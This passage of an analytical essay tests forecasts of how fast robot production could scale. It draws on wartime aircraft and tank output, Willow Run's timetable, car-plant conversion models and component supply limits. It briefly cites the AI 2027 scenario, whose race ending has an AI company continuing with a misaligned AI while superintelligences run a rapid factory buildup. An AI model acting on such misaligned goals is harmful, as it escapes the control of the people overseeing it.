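It is less clear whether the history favours multiplying. If shocks multiplied growth by a fairly constant factor, the six ratios should be closer together than the six wartime multiples. They are slightly more spread out, since the largest ratio is 3.9 times the smallest and the largest wartime multiple is 3.5 times the smallest. Among the four cases inside the range, the ratios are closer together than the multiples, but nearly all of that improvement comes from American tanks, whose pre-war growth rate depends heavily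 on which years are chosen.

A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by choosing a case that was growing about as fast before its shock as the robot is growing now. When the two rates are equal, all three methods give the same answer. The rows for fighters and Soviet tanks hardly vary in the drone table because their pre-war multiples of 1.25 and 1.32 are close to the drones' 1.29.

Humanoid production would be growing about 2.5-fold a year in 2027, and the closest wartime match is American tank production, at 2.57-fold. All three methods then give between 16 and 18 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, near the middle of the published range. The choice of method therefore makes little difference here, but the tank figures remain uncertain.

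The starting rate for drones may already include part of a demand shock. Their 33-month doubling time comes from 2022 to 2025, when the war in Ukraine was raising demand for military drones, and their current multiple of 1.29 is close to the 1.32 that Denain and Rivière report for FPV drones after the war began. Multiplying the starting rate by 1.4 to 2.2 may therefore add a second shock to the first. The result could still be right if robots that replace manual workers create far more demand than the war did, but a pre-war rate would be a better starting point for estimating the effect of a single shock.

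### What factories and parts would allow

Growth rates from past wars suggest that an expansion of a certain size is physically possible, but they don't show what would limit robot production. Denain and Rivière therefore also estimate output from the factories and parts that robot makers would need, and get a lower figure. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their estimate from the historical cases was 10 to 30 million.

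Building new factories causes the first delay. In Shanghai, Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months for China when money is not a constraint. Builders in most Western countries need two years or more. Companies there can save time by refitting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months.

One estimate of the factory space humanoids would need is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant run by the American company Agility Robotics. If the plant reaches 60% of Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

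That estimate depends on RoboFab greatly increasing its output, which is currently only 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, the same 10 million humanoids would take about 250 such factories. The comparison with car plants makes the higher density believable for a mature production line, but a new line would probably not reach it in its first months.

Labour looks like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the 20 factories would take about 40,000 workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Most would not need advanced skills, so firms could train them during construction. At the staffing density planned for RoboFab, which was to have 500 workers, the factories would need nearly 800,000, ignoring any economies of scale.

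The time it takes to build factories can explain most of the gap between the two estimates. If the shock arrives at the end of 2027, firms spend much of 2028 building, which leaves about two years of full-speed production instead of three. If humanoid output grows on its existing trend in 2028 and the historical acceleration applies only in 2029 and 2030, output reaches 6 to 16 million a year, which is most of the way from the original range down to the lower estimate.

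Whether to subtract the delay from a wartime growth rate, such as the one for American fighter production, depends on the period the rate covers. Wartime producers also had to build plants, so a rate measured from the start of the emergency already includes the slow early months, and subtracting another year would count the delay twice. If the rate is measured from when the new plants were opening, the subtraction is correct.

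Parts are the other constraint. Denain and Rivière compared the world's current output of each component with the number one humanoid needs. The production ceilings below assume that humanoid makers could buy the entire world supply, so the real limits are lower. The last column shows how much supply would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
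|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws (each) | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
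| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin quickly with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Humanoids typically contain 20 to 40 reducers. The table omits cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring because the world already makes far more of them than robots would need.

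Reducers can be made without clean rooms, and to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres that chips require. Chinese suppliers are also expanding aggressively and accepting lower margins. Denain and Rivière therefore expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. An increase of that size would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

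The 10- to 30-fold increase is a judgement about how fast an industry can expand under pressure. Over the three years after the shock, it works out to growth of 2.2- to 3.1-fold a year, about as fast as American fighter output grew in the war. The estimate from parts assumes that reducer makers could manage something like a wartime expansion, so it is not a fully independent check on the estimate from history.

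Robot hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that if enough of the industry follows, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more. A threefold rise would cut the 5 to 15 million humanoids to 1.7 to 5 million. They doubt this would matter much at first, because warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity, and better software has often let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

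Quadruped makers would compete with humanoid makers for planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière give 8 to 15 million a year as a good central estimate for quadruped production at the end of 2030, compared with 15 to 60 million from the historical cases. In their figures, each quadruped needs four planetary reducers and each humanoid six. Making 5 to 10 million humanoids and 8 to 15 million quadrupeds in the same year would take 62 to 120 million reducers, or 21 to 40 times current world output. The upper half of that range exceeds the 30-fold increase they consider plausible, so the two forecasts are unlikely to both come true at their high ends.

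Drones face fewer limits, since Ukrainian producers expanded without large purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030, and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically plausible. They expect propellers, and possibly chips, to be the eventual constraint. The two approaches give similar estimates for drones, since the historical cases gave 150 to 600 million.

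All the component ceilings are uncertain. Denain and Rivière warn that public data are scarce and that their figures for parts such as servo motors and torque sensors are probably too low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says demand for robots and their components is nearly impossible to estimate because robots have no standard list of parts and the supply-chain data are poor. In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, McKinsey says the suppliers of many critical humanoid parts are still at an early stage for large-scale production, and expects them to invest more as demand rises.

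Forecasts that do not assume a sudden shock are far lower. Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*, reported JPMorgan's estimate that American factories will make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and could make 1.5 million by 2035. The estimate covers only the United States, so it does not contradict a world total in the millions. But it implies that output would grow only about 1.3-fold a year after 2030, roughly as fast as Soviet tank output was growing before the German invasion.

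## Separating converted factories from newly built industry

Most of the projections so far start from today's robot output and multiply it. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, started instead from the world's car factories and arrived at a billion robots a year.

The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg in total. Todd assumed that a humanoid weighs 80 kg and that car factories would turn out half as many kilograms of robot as of car, which he called 50% conversion efficiency:

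135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 844 million robots a year

Todd rounded this to a billion and guessed that manufacturers might reach that number in under five years. Forethought later referred readers to the article for estimates of how fast robot production could grow.

The same article has a much slower case, in which car factories can't or don't switch. At the time of the article, robot makers were producing about 10,000 humanoids a year. Tesla often more than doubled its car output in a single year, so Todd assumed robot output would double every year. Getting from 10,000 to a billion takes 17 doublings, or 17 years.

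The two answers come from different models:

conversion: yearly output = existing capacity × share converted × robots per unit of capacity

growth: yearly output after t years = starting output × (annual growth multiple)^t

In the conversion model, the number of robots the world makes today hardly matters. Output jumps as plants switch over, then stops rising when no convertible plants remain. To increase output further, manufacturers have to build new factories, and Todd expected this growth to be significantly slower. He gave 30% annual growth as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it. At that rate, going from one billion robots a year to ten billion would take about nine years.

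In the growth model, the starting output matters a great deal and the formula sets no limit on growth. Timothy B. Lee seems to have had something like this model in mind in his debate with Cotra. His estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass production is close to Todd's 17. Much of the gap between Lee's estimate and Todd's five-year figure may therefore depend on whether car plants can be converted.

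### Tenfold growth every year

In the LessWrong thread *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Daniel Kokotajlo first inferred from the aircraft record that robot output might grow tenfold a year "for a couple years". Kokotajlo then extended that rate to five years, guessing that output could go from 10,000 to a billion in that time in a world without superintelligence, and much faster in a world with it.

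That last step is a mistake. As Kokotajlo remembered the record, wartime production rose tenfold in one to two years and then doubled yearly. Growth at that pace would multiply robot production by 80 to 160 in five years, to between 0.8 and 1.6 million a year. Even if production grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled three times, it would reach only 8 million a year.

Kokotajlo remembered wartime production growth fairly accurately, at least at the slower end. American output of all military aircraft grew ninefold from 1939 to 1941 and 45-fold by 1944. The same 45-fold growth would take robots from 10,000 to 450,000. Heavy bomber output grew faster, by about 250-fold in four years. But tenfold growth every year would have raised American output of military aircraft from 2,141 in 1939 to 214 million in 1944.

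Todd's reply that wartime producers "didn't quite achieve that" understated the shortfall, since total aircraft output was too low by a factor of about 2,000. Todd still thought the two of them roughly agreed about the human-run case. That makes sense if Todd was thinking of converted car plants, because the conversion model can reach a billion without a year of tenfold growth.

The table compares the growth paths with a scenario in which manufacturers convert a fifth of the world's car capacity to robot production each year, at Todd's ratio of robots to cars.

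| Year | Converting a fifth of car capacity a year | Doubling every year | Tenfold once, then doubling | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 169 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 338 million | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 506 million | 80,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 4 | 675 million | 160,000 | 800,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | 844 million | 320,000 | 1.6 million | 1 billion |

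In the conversion column, output rises about 17,000-fold in the first year but only 1.25-fold in the fifth, so the average growth rate over those five years would be useless for predicting the sixth.

The figure of one billion could therefore still be right after the correction to Kokotajlo's arithmetic, but aircraft growth rates no longer support it. The relevant wartime evidence is how much of the car industry switched production, what it switched to, and how long that took.

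### How much the war converted

Most of the increase in American aircraft output came from plants or extensions built after 1939, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history. Floor space for making airframes, engines and propellers rose from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943. Twelve prewar aircraft plants, all greatly enlarged, made more than half of all airframes by weight between 1940 and 1944, and new assembly plants made over 35%. Willow Run, the usual example of a car company switching to bombers, was one of these new plants, and the government paid for it.

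Thorpe's plant-by-plant list in *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* gives a similar impression. It marks 15 of its 52 sites for 1944 as new construction and 13 as converted. All 13 converted sites are also labeled "smaller unit". The other 24 sites are marked as neither new nor converted, and some were probably existing car plants, so the list can't be used to work out the proportions of new and converted plants.

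Car companies were slow to convert partly for commercial reasons. Sales were booming in 1940 and 1941, and no company would give up its place in the market unless its rivals did the same. The companies said only 10 to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry put the figure at 50%. The government stopped passenger car production after January 1942, and by June about 66% of the industry's machine tools were on war work.

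This episode supports Todd's case in one way, because the people who ran the factories badly underestimated what their tools could do. But they found that out only because of a government ban. Todd expects early profit margins of 90 to 99% on robots to have the same effect as the ban, though he conceded in the thread that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

"War work" also included many products similar to cars. In 1941, motor vehicles and their parts made up more than half of the industry's munitions output by value, and they needed little or no conversion. In aircraft, carmakers did best with engines, the part most like their own product. They built well over half of all American aircraft engines from July 1940 to August 1945, but only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled complete planes on a large scale. The Air Corps had judged in 1940 that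 car factories would need extensive alterations to provide the space and clearances for assembling aircraft.

Companies took about 23 months to build a new engine plant and bring it into full operation. Even converting a car engine plant took about as long, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building. New aircraft assembly plants needed 31 months on average, including 18 to produce a first acceptable plane. Across all types of plant, conversion was usually quicker than new construction. But machinery and equipment accounted for about 61% of the money spent on plants under the Army Air Forces' programme and buildings for only 35%, so a company that reuses a building and replaces its contents still has to pay most of the cost of a new plant.

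The car industry's managers and engineers may have contributed more to aircraft production than its machinery and facilities did; the official history ranks them first. Todd's calculation leaves out managers and engineers, although they are a reason to expect carmakers to expand robot output faster than a start-up could.

### From cars to robots

Todd assumes that a kilogram of robot takes about twice as much factory capacity as a kilogram of car. Several commenters in the LessWrong thread thought this was too low. One pointed out that a humanoid has more different motors and joints than a car. Another suggested that the materials in a humanoid might need twice as much processing as the same weight of materials in a car.

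*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942), a paper on converting car plants, compares the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 machining operations and the Cadillac's took 25. The crankshafts were much closer, at 80 operations and 62. A single multiplier for complexity can therefore be about right for one part and far too low for another.

Todd accepted the extra factor of two and said he should have included it. He doubted it would change the conclusion, since he was estimating only to an order of magnitude, and noted that some robots would be lighter or not humanoid. When a commenter objected that people would still want cars, Todd answered that even converting half the factories would produce half a billion robots. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together the two adjustments cut the estimate from 844 million robots to 211 million.

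Capacity can also be measured by cost or floor space instead of weight. Todd expects a humanoid to cost about $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make, once output has risen 1,000-fold, and perhaps $2,000 eventually. If manufacturers spent as much on robots as they now spend on cars, they could make 90 million at the higher cost or 450 million at the lower one. At the densities Denain and Rivière use, a square foot of factory produces about as many humanoids as cars.

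| Measure of capacity | Humanoids a year if all car plants switched |
|---|---|
| Weight, at Todd's 50% efficiency | 844 million |
| Weight, with a further factor of two for processing | 422 million |
| Cost, at $2,000 a robot | 450 million |
| Cost, at $10,000 a robot | 90 million |
| Floor space | about 80 million |

The cost figures probably deserve more weight than the others, because the cost of a car includes its suppliers' work. Based on those figures, Todd's estimate of a billion seems to depend on robots first becoming very cheap, which by his own reasoning requires a very large increase in output. An estimate near 100 million seems safer for the early years of a conversion, and it is still far more than the growth model gives after five years of doubling.

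A reader who commented on Todd's original post worried mainly about suppliers. The reader argued that the car factory is rarely the bottleneck, since whole regions of smaller firms supply its motors, pumps and seats. The reader added that workers still build comparable precision machines largely by hand and that each humanoid would need its own calibration, and guessed that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Kokotajlo took nearly the opposite view, arguing that cars and humanoids use the same basic components to similar tolerances, and that carmakers need one very expensive machine, the giant casting press, that robot makers don't need.

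Tesla's experience gives some support to both. The carmaker developed a humanoid robot but has found the hands hard to manufacture. Commenters also raised rare earth metals and computer chips, and a car plant can't be converted to make either.

Batteries look like less of a problem. Todd passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium output. Denain and Rivière put world battery production at 2 billion kWh a year, or 2 kWh for each of a billion robots. Tesla's Optimus humanoid draws about 0.3 kW by Todd's figure, so 2 kWh would run it for nearly seven hours. Needing ten times as much would mean giving every robot a battery that lasts almost three days. Robots that work around the clock would wear out their batteries, which adds to demand, but any electric car plants that switched to making robots would free up the batteries they now use.

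### What a conversion forecast has to specify

Anyone who forecasts a conversion should specify what existing capacity is being converted and what fraction of the work it can do. Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is a good test case because Tesla has replaced its Model S and Model X line there with one for its Optimus robot.

The last cars came off the line in early May 2026, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Tesla announced on 21 October that production had begun. The interval of about five and a half months is slightly shorter than the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière allow for refitting a car plant. One of their examples is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles, a much smaller change of product than Tesla's.

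But Tesla tore out most of the old line and installed new equipment, including a production line bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. It mainly reused the building, along with whatever staff and manufacturing experience carried over, so Fremont resembles a new wartime plant whose building already existed.

Optimus output is rising much more slowly than the refit might suggest. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 易 (2026) reported that Tesla had not disclosed how many robots it was making, and that Elon Musk thought the goal of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, was at least a year away. Optimus has some 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the weakest point in the supply chain would determine how fast production grew. Hands are the hardest part of the hardware, partly because they need custom gears. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries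 to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reported that durability and the robot's AI were also delaying deliveries to customers. Musk's dates deserve some scepticism too. According to Electrek, he said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and admitted a year later that none were doing useful work.

A plant that can do 90% of the work on a robot can produce only as many robots as the supply of the remaining parts allows. A forecaster therefore needs the conversion model for the steps that existing plants can take over and the growth model for everything else, and the slower of the two determines the forecast.

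Production of the reducers in humanoid robots' joints would probably take longer to scale up than assembly. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, but only over the first three years after a demand shock. If that pace continued, reducer makers would need roughly 7 to 10 years to supply a billion robots a year, even if every car plant were ready to assemble them. Carmakers and their suppliers already cut gears in enormous numbers, and they could shorten that time if their machines can hold the tolerances that reducers require.

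## Adjusting a wartime timetable for management by advanced AI

If people run the expansion, makers of joint gears might need 7 to 10 years to supply a billion robots a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead assume that superintelligent AI runs it. In one ending of their scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and in the other, planners expect to reach that rate by mid-2028.

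Their appendix on the robot economy begins with the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks. AI systems would convert existing factories to make robots, the robots would help build better factories, and the cycle would continue until the robot economy was as large as the human one. They guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories "about 5x faster" than wartime managers did, but say they are very uncertain.

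*AI 2027* doesn't state how long the wartime conversion took. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the interview that launched the scenario, Alexander told Patel that it took three years from the decision to build bombers to the point at which factories made one an hour. Alexander's threefold speed-up would shorten that to one year, and a fivefold speed-up would shorten it to just over seven months.

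The two endings imply still other factors. In the race ending, the AI company continues with a misaligned AI, and in the slowdown ending, it stops to rebuild its AI more safely.

| Version | Conversion starts | A million robots a month | Months | Speed-up over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's interview | When superintelligences start wanting robots | A year later | 12 | 3 |
| Appendix | Not stated | Not stated | 7 | 5 |
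| Race ending, from January | January 2028 | End of 2028 | 12 | 3 |
| Race ending, from mid-year | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | 6 | 6 |
| Slowdown ending | February 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) | 4 to 5 | 7 to 9 |

The race ending has two rows because conversion could be dated from around the start of 2028, when its AI gains wide autonomy, or from mid-2028, when the new factory zones first appear. Either start date gives a speedup reasonably close to the "about 5x" in the appendix. The slowdown ending fits that figure less well, because its conversion is faster than 5x even though it starts two months before superintelligence arrives, under an AI only somewhat better than top human experts.

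Kokotajlo and colleagues take only the duration from the wartime example. They base the number of robots on the American car industry, which they say makes about a million cars a month. They estimate that converting a tenth of its factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one robot for each car those factories now make. Reaching a million a month would require either converting the whole industry or making more robots per car, such as the roughly nine implied by Todd's weight-based estimate. Their million also includes self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment, so it is easier to reach than a million humanoids.

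The calendar dates matter less than the durations. By September 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2029, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him that month. A later arrival delays the start of the conversion but is no reason to change its estimated length.

### What happened at Willow Run

Alexander's figure of three years is accurate. The dates below come from the *Chronology* in a scholarly book on Willow Run, except for the start of parts production. That date and the output for April 1943 come from The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

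| Milestone | Date | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Army Air Corps issues letters of intent to Ford | 21 February 1941 | 0 |
| Ford breaks ground | 18 April 1941 | 2 |
| Ford starts making parts | September 1941 | 7 |
| First complete B-24 bomber | 10 September 1942 | 19 |
| 146 bombers in a month | April 1943 | 26 |
| One bomber every 63 minutes | March 1944 | 37 |

The Henry Ford puts the peak a month later, in April 1944, when the plant produced 453 bombers in 468 working hours. Staff worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so "a bomber an hour" counted only working hours. Averaged over the whole month, the plant produced one every 95 minutes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory* says the plant produced a bomber every hour "of the day and night", which would have been 720 that month.

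Charles Sorensen, the Ford executive who planned the Willow Run plant, remembered it succeeding sooner than it did. Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) quotes his memoir, which says the plant took two years to build and "came through on schedule with a bomber an hour". But in August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted Ford over its repeated failure to meet production schedules, and the plant was still seven months from producing a bomber an hour. A forecaster who trusted the memoir would start from 24 months and get eight months with a threefold speed-up.

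Willow Run was a new plant on farmland that belonged to Henry Ford. Alexander correctly wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory, but he told Patel that the government bought up or otherwise obtained car factories and converted them.

The dates suggest that a real conversion, with the building already in place, would not go much faster. Ford was making parts about five months after breaking ground, while contractors were still finishing other sections of the plant. Even if a ready-made building had saved all seven months before parts production began, 30 months would have remained. Ford spent most of the time learning to build a complete bomber and then learning to build many. Carmakers that converted their own engine plants needed about 23 months to reach full operation, mainly because they had to wait for special machinery.

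Alexander also called this the fastest conversion the team could find. According to *The Production Record*, Ford entered production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Willow Run was exceptional for its eventual scale rather than its speed. It produced its first bomber about as quickly as other new aircraft plants produced their first planes, but took roughly six months longer than their 31-month average to reach full output.

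The 37 months also exclude the time taken to design the aircraft. Consolidated Aircraft had already designed the B-24 and was building it in San Diego when Ford became involved, so Ford had to work out how to mass-produce an existing aircraft. In the scenario, AI systems design new robots and convert the factories within the same few months. A forecaster who uses the Willow Run timetable should count from the point when a robot worth mass-producing exists, or add time for designing one.

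### Where to start and stop the clock

The table applies the factors of three and five, and Todd's range of 2 to 10 from *How quickly could robots scale up?*, to three ways of timing Willow Run. All figures are in months.

| Period | Wartime | 2x | 3x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of intent to first bomber | 19 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Letters of intent to a bomber an hour | 37 | 18 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
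| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes to a bomber an hour | 46 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 5 |

Ending the count at the first bomber halves every answer, but sources disagree about when that bomber was produced. Business Insider describes a bomber taking off from the airfield beside the plant on 15 May 1942, four months before the *Chronology* dates the plant's first. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* says the first one left the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, which would be June at the latest. The May date would shorten the first row to 15 months.

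But a first aircraft is a poor match for a forecast of monthly output. Ford built only 56 bombers in 1942 by the museum's count, or 24 by the Army Air Forces' count, and the plant then needed another 18 months to reach its peak. Tesla likewise began making its Optimus robot when the target rate was still at least a year away. Since Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a monthly rate, the second row is the right one to use.

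The third row counts from May 1940, when the national programme began in earnest. Much of that summer was wasted. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* recounts that Congress lowered the limit on manufacturers' profits and the companies refused to sign contracts. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. British and French orders, by contrast, may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. A timetable that starts with Ford's letters of intent omits these effects.

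### One plant's timetable and a national growth rate

The 37-month figure is for one factory. A factory that starts from nothing has no meaningful growth rate in its first year, and its output stops growing when it reaches the planned level. National output depends on how many factories can start at once, and they all need machine tools, managers and suppliers. At its peak, Willow Run made about 5% of the country's military aircraft by number. Making a million robots a month would take about 12 plants the size of the one Tesla is planning at Fremont, all reaching full output at the same time.

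A speed-up factor also does something different to a growth rate. Dividing every duration by a factor *s* means raising the annual growth multiple to the power *s*:

new annual multiple = (wartime annual multiple)^*s*

The number of aircraft the United States produced doubled each year from 1940 to 1944. A fivefold speed-up would mean five doublings a year, or 32-fold growth, and a threefold speed-up would mean three doublings, or eightfold growth.

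Suppose the robot industry starts from 200,000 humanoids a year, as Denain and Rivière expect for the end of 2027. Reaching a million a month would take a 60-fold increase, or about six years at the wartime growth rate. The threefold speed-up cuts this to two years and the fivefold one to 14 months. These times are about twice as long as the ones based on Willow Run, although both sets use data from the same war and the same speed-up factors.

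Which record fits better depends on whether car plants can all switch at once. If they can, many factories follow something like the Willow Run timetable at the same time, and the shorter times are reasonable. If parts have to come from a small industry that grows step by step, the national rate is the safer guide.

### What better management could save

The housing for Willow Run's workers is a good example of the "comedy of errors" that Alexander mentioned. The plant was about 35 miles from Detroit, and Ford and the government assumed workers would commute. By June 1942 it had 22,435 workers. Federal officials had announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in May, but the War Production Board cut it to 2,500 in August, and in October the plan changed to temporary housing. Meanwhile, state police evicted workers camping near the plant. The first family apartments opened in August 1943, two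 months after employment had peaked at 42,506.

A competent planner with a headcount forecast could have foreseen this problem in 1941, and solving it required no new technology. An AI able to keep track of the whole project should avoid this kind of mistake.

The shortage of managers across the industry is stronger evidence for a speed-up. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* quotes a study which found that the time they needed to expand their management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". Advanced AI would make managers abundant, because a company could copy a good AI manager as often as it liked. But the quoted phrase doesn't show how many months of delay the shortage caused.

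Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect AI to direct the work in far more detail than any human could. In the slowdown ending, superintelligences watch through workers' phones and tell the workers where each piece goes, while other copies stay on calls with every supplier. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that people with no knowledge of construction could build this way. Willow Run trained new staff in classrooms throughout the war, so needing less training would have saved significant time there.

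Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If "a few" means three, output would grow about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the ordinary wartime growth of aircraft output. The estimate is far more ambitious than the same rate for one favoured product because it covers physical production as a whole. However, it gives little direct support for a pace several times faster than the war's.

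Most of the argument for a specific number relies on the example of Elon Musk. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Kokotajlo wrote that SpaceX seems to go about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, and that superintelligence should be at least as far above Musk as Musk is above typical competitors. Alexander argued that Musk speeds things up by pressing workers about individual parts, but is limited by his own hours. A rocket's supply chain might have 10,000 parts, and a separate copy of an AI could work on each one full-time. The scenario also cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though Kokotajlo and colleagues take it "with a massive grain of salt".

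These comparisons show that some human organisations are several times faster than others, but Willow Run was already one of the fast ones. Alexander attributes its speed to near-unlimited money and government support, talented leaders and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. The 37 months therefore already reflect part of the gap between a typical company and an exceptional one, so a forecaster who adjusts the figure for the full gap counts that part twice.

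Political priority also gives little reason to shorten the timetable. In the scenario, governments waive red tape because they fear losing an arms race, but the wartime US government had comparable motives and stronger powers. An AI-managed buildup would need government backing on that scale just to match Willow Run. Such backing could shorten the timetable only where wartime politics caused delay, as in the summer of 1940.

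### What faster thinking may not shorten

Better management speeds up some steps and leaves others alone. If *u* is the number of months that no manager could avoid, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then:

total months = *u* + (37 − *u*) ÷ *s*

If six months are unavoidable and AI speeds up the rest tenfold, the total is nine months, an overall speed-up of about four times. If 12 months are unavoidable, the overall speed-up falls to two and a half times. Even if AI does everything else instantly, a fivefold overall speed-up requires the unavoidable part to be shorter than seven and a half months.

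Consolidated needed 250 hours of labour to assemble the centre section of a B-24's wing, and The Henry Ford reports that Ford's permanent fixture reduced this to one hour. Speeding up this important step 250-fold made the plant as a whole faster by far less, because other steps then limited output.

Waiting for machinery is the part of the timetable most likely to be unavoidable. AI could order machines sooner, choose simpler ones or persuade suppliers to run extra shifts, but toolmakers would still need time to build and ship them. The Cotra and Lee debate includes the present-day example of Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will still need years to replace most taxis, partly because factories take time to build. Waymo doesn't have unlimited money or a wartime government behind it, so it is better evidence about the speed of ordinary expansion than about the speed possible in an emergency.

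Patel objected in the interview that bombers were presumably much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that the bomber factories of the time were also much less sophisticated than a modern car factory. Patel started to answer that this would affect the speed of conversion too, but moved on to medicine, and they never settled the question.

Alexander's reply works if the difficulty of switching depends on how much the new product differs from the old one, and if that difference is about the same now as it was in wartime. Todd questioned the second condition in the LessWrong thread, suggesting that a wartime car plant may have been much closer to a wartime aircraft plant than a modern car plant is to an advanced robot factory. Willow Run gives some support to the objection, because Ford knew more about mass production than almost anyone and still struggled to adapt its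 methods to a plane with more than 300,000 rivets. The difference between products seems to have mattered a good deal in 1942, and nobody in the discussion measured it for robots.

Some knowledge comes only from trying things. Patel pointed out that SpaceX, even with extremely capable people, needed two decades of experiments and unexpected failures to get from a small rocket to a very large one. Kokotajlo agreed that superintelligences would need practical experience, but he expected them to gain it faster because there would be about a million of them, thinking perhaps 50 times faster than people and learning more from each experiment. The last advantage seems the most relevant to factories. If a robot hand wears out after 1,000 hours of use, thinking faster doesn't shorten the test, but an AI that learns more from each failure would need fewer rounds of testing. Companies can also test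 many hands at once and overload them to make them fail sooner.

Only some of the delay from design changes at Willow Run was avoidable. The Army issued eight changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice, and later ones forced Ford to make slow and expensive alterations to its assembly line. Many changes to American aircraft came from combat, where crews discovered that they needed more range, armour or guns. Better managers could not have foreseen all of these needs, and robot makers will presumably learn of similar ones from their first large customers. But better managers could have handled the changes better, as the Army Air Forces eventually did by letting factories build standard models and sending the finished planes to separate centres for modification.

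### Whether the adjusted figure is a floor

Alexander, who helped to explain the forecast, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he was sceptical of very fast automation, although he had only "vague heuristics" to object with and thought that Kokotajlo and the others had done their research. He found the three-year precedent reasonable but doubted the step from three years to one.

Todd's range of speed-ups would cut his five-year estimate for converted car factories to between six months and two and a half years. In the LessWrong thread, he agreed that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.

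Kokotajlo holds the most confident position. He argued in that thread that if superintelligence is involved at every level, the lower bound on speed should be a human precedent such as the wartime expansion, made perhaps five times faster. He looked to physics and biology for the upper bound. He told Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks and algae in hours, so a robot economy that doubled every few weeks should be possible in principle.

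A lower bound should hold even if things go fairly badly, but this one uses a factor of five, which is the best guess in the scenario's own appendix. If the true factor were two, the supposed lower bound would be two and a half times too fast. The grass and algae examples don't resolve this problem, because they show what is physically possible, not what a converted car plant would do in its first year.

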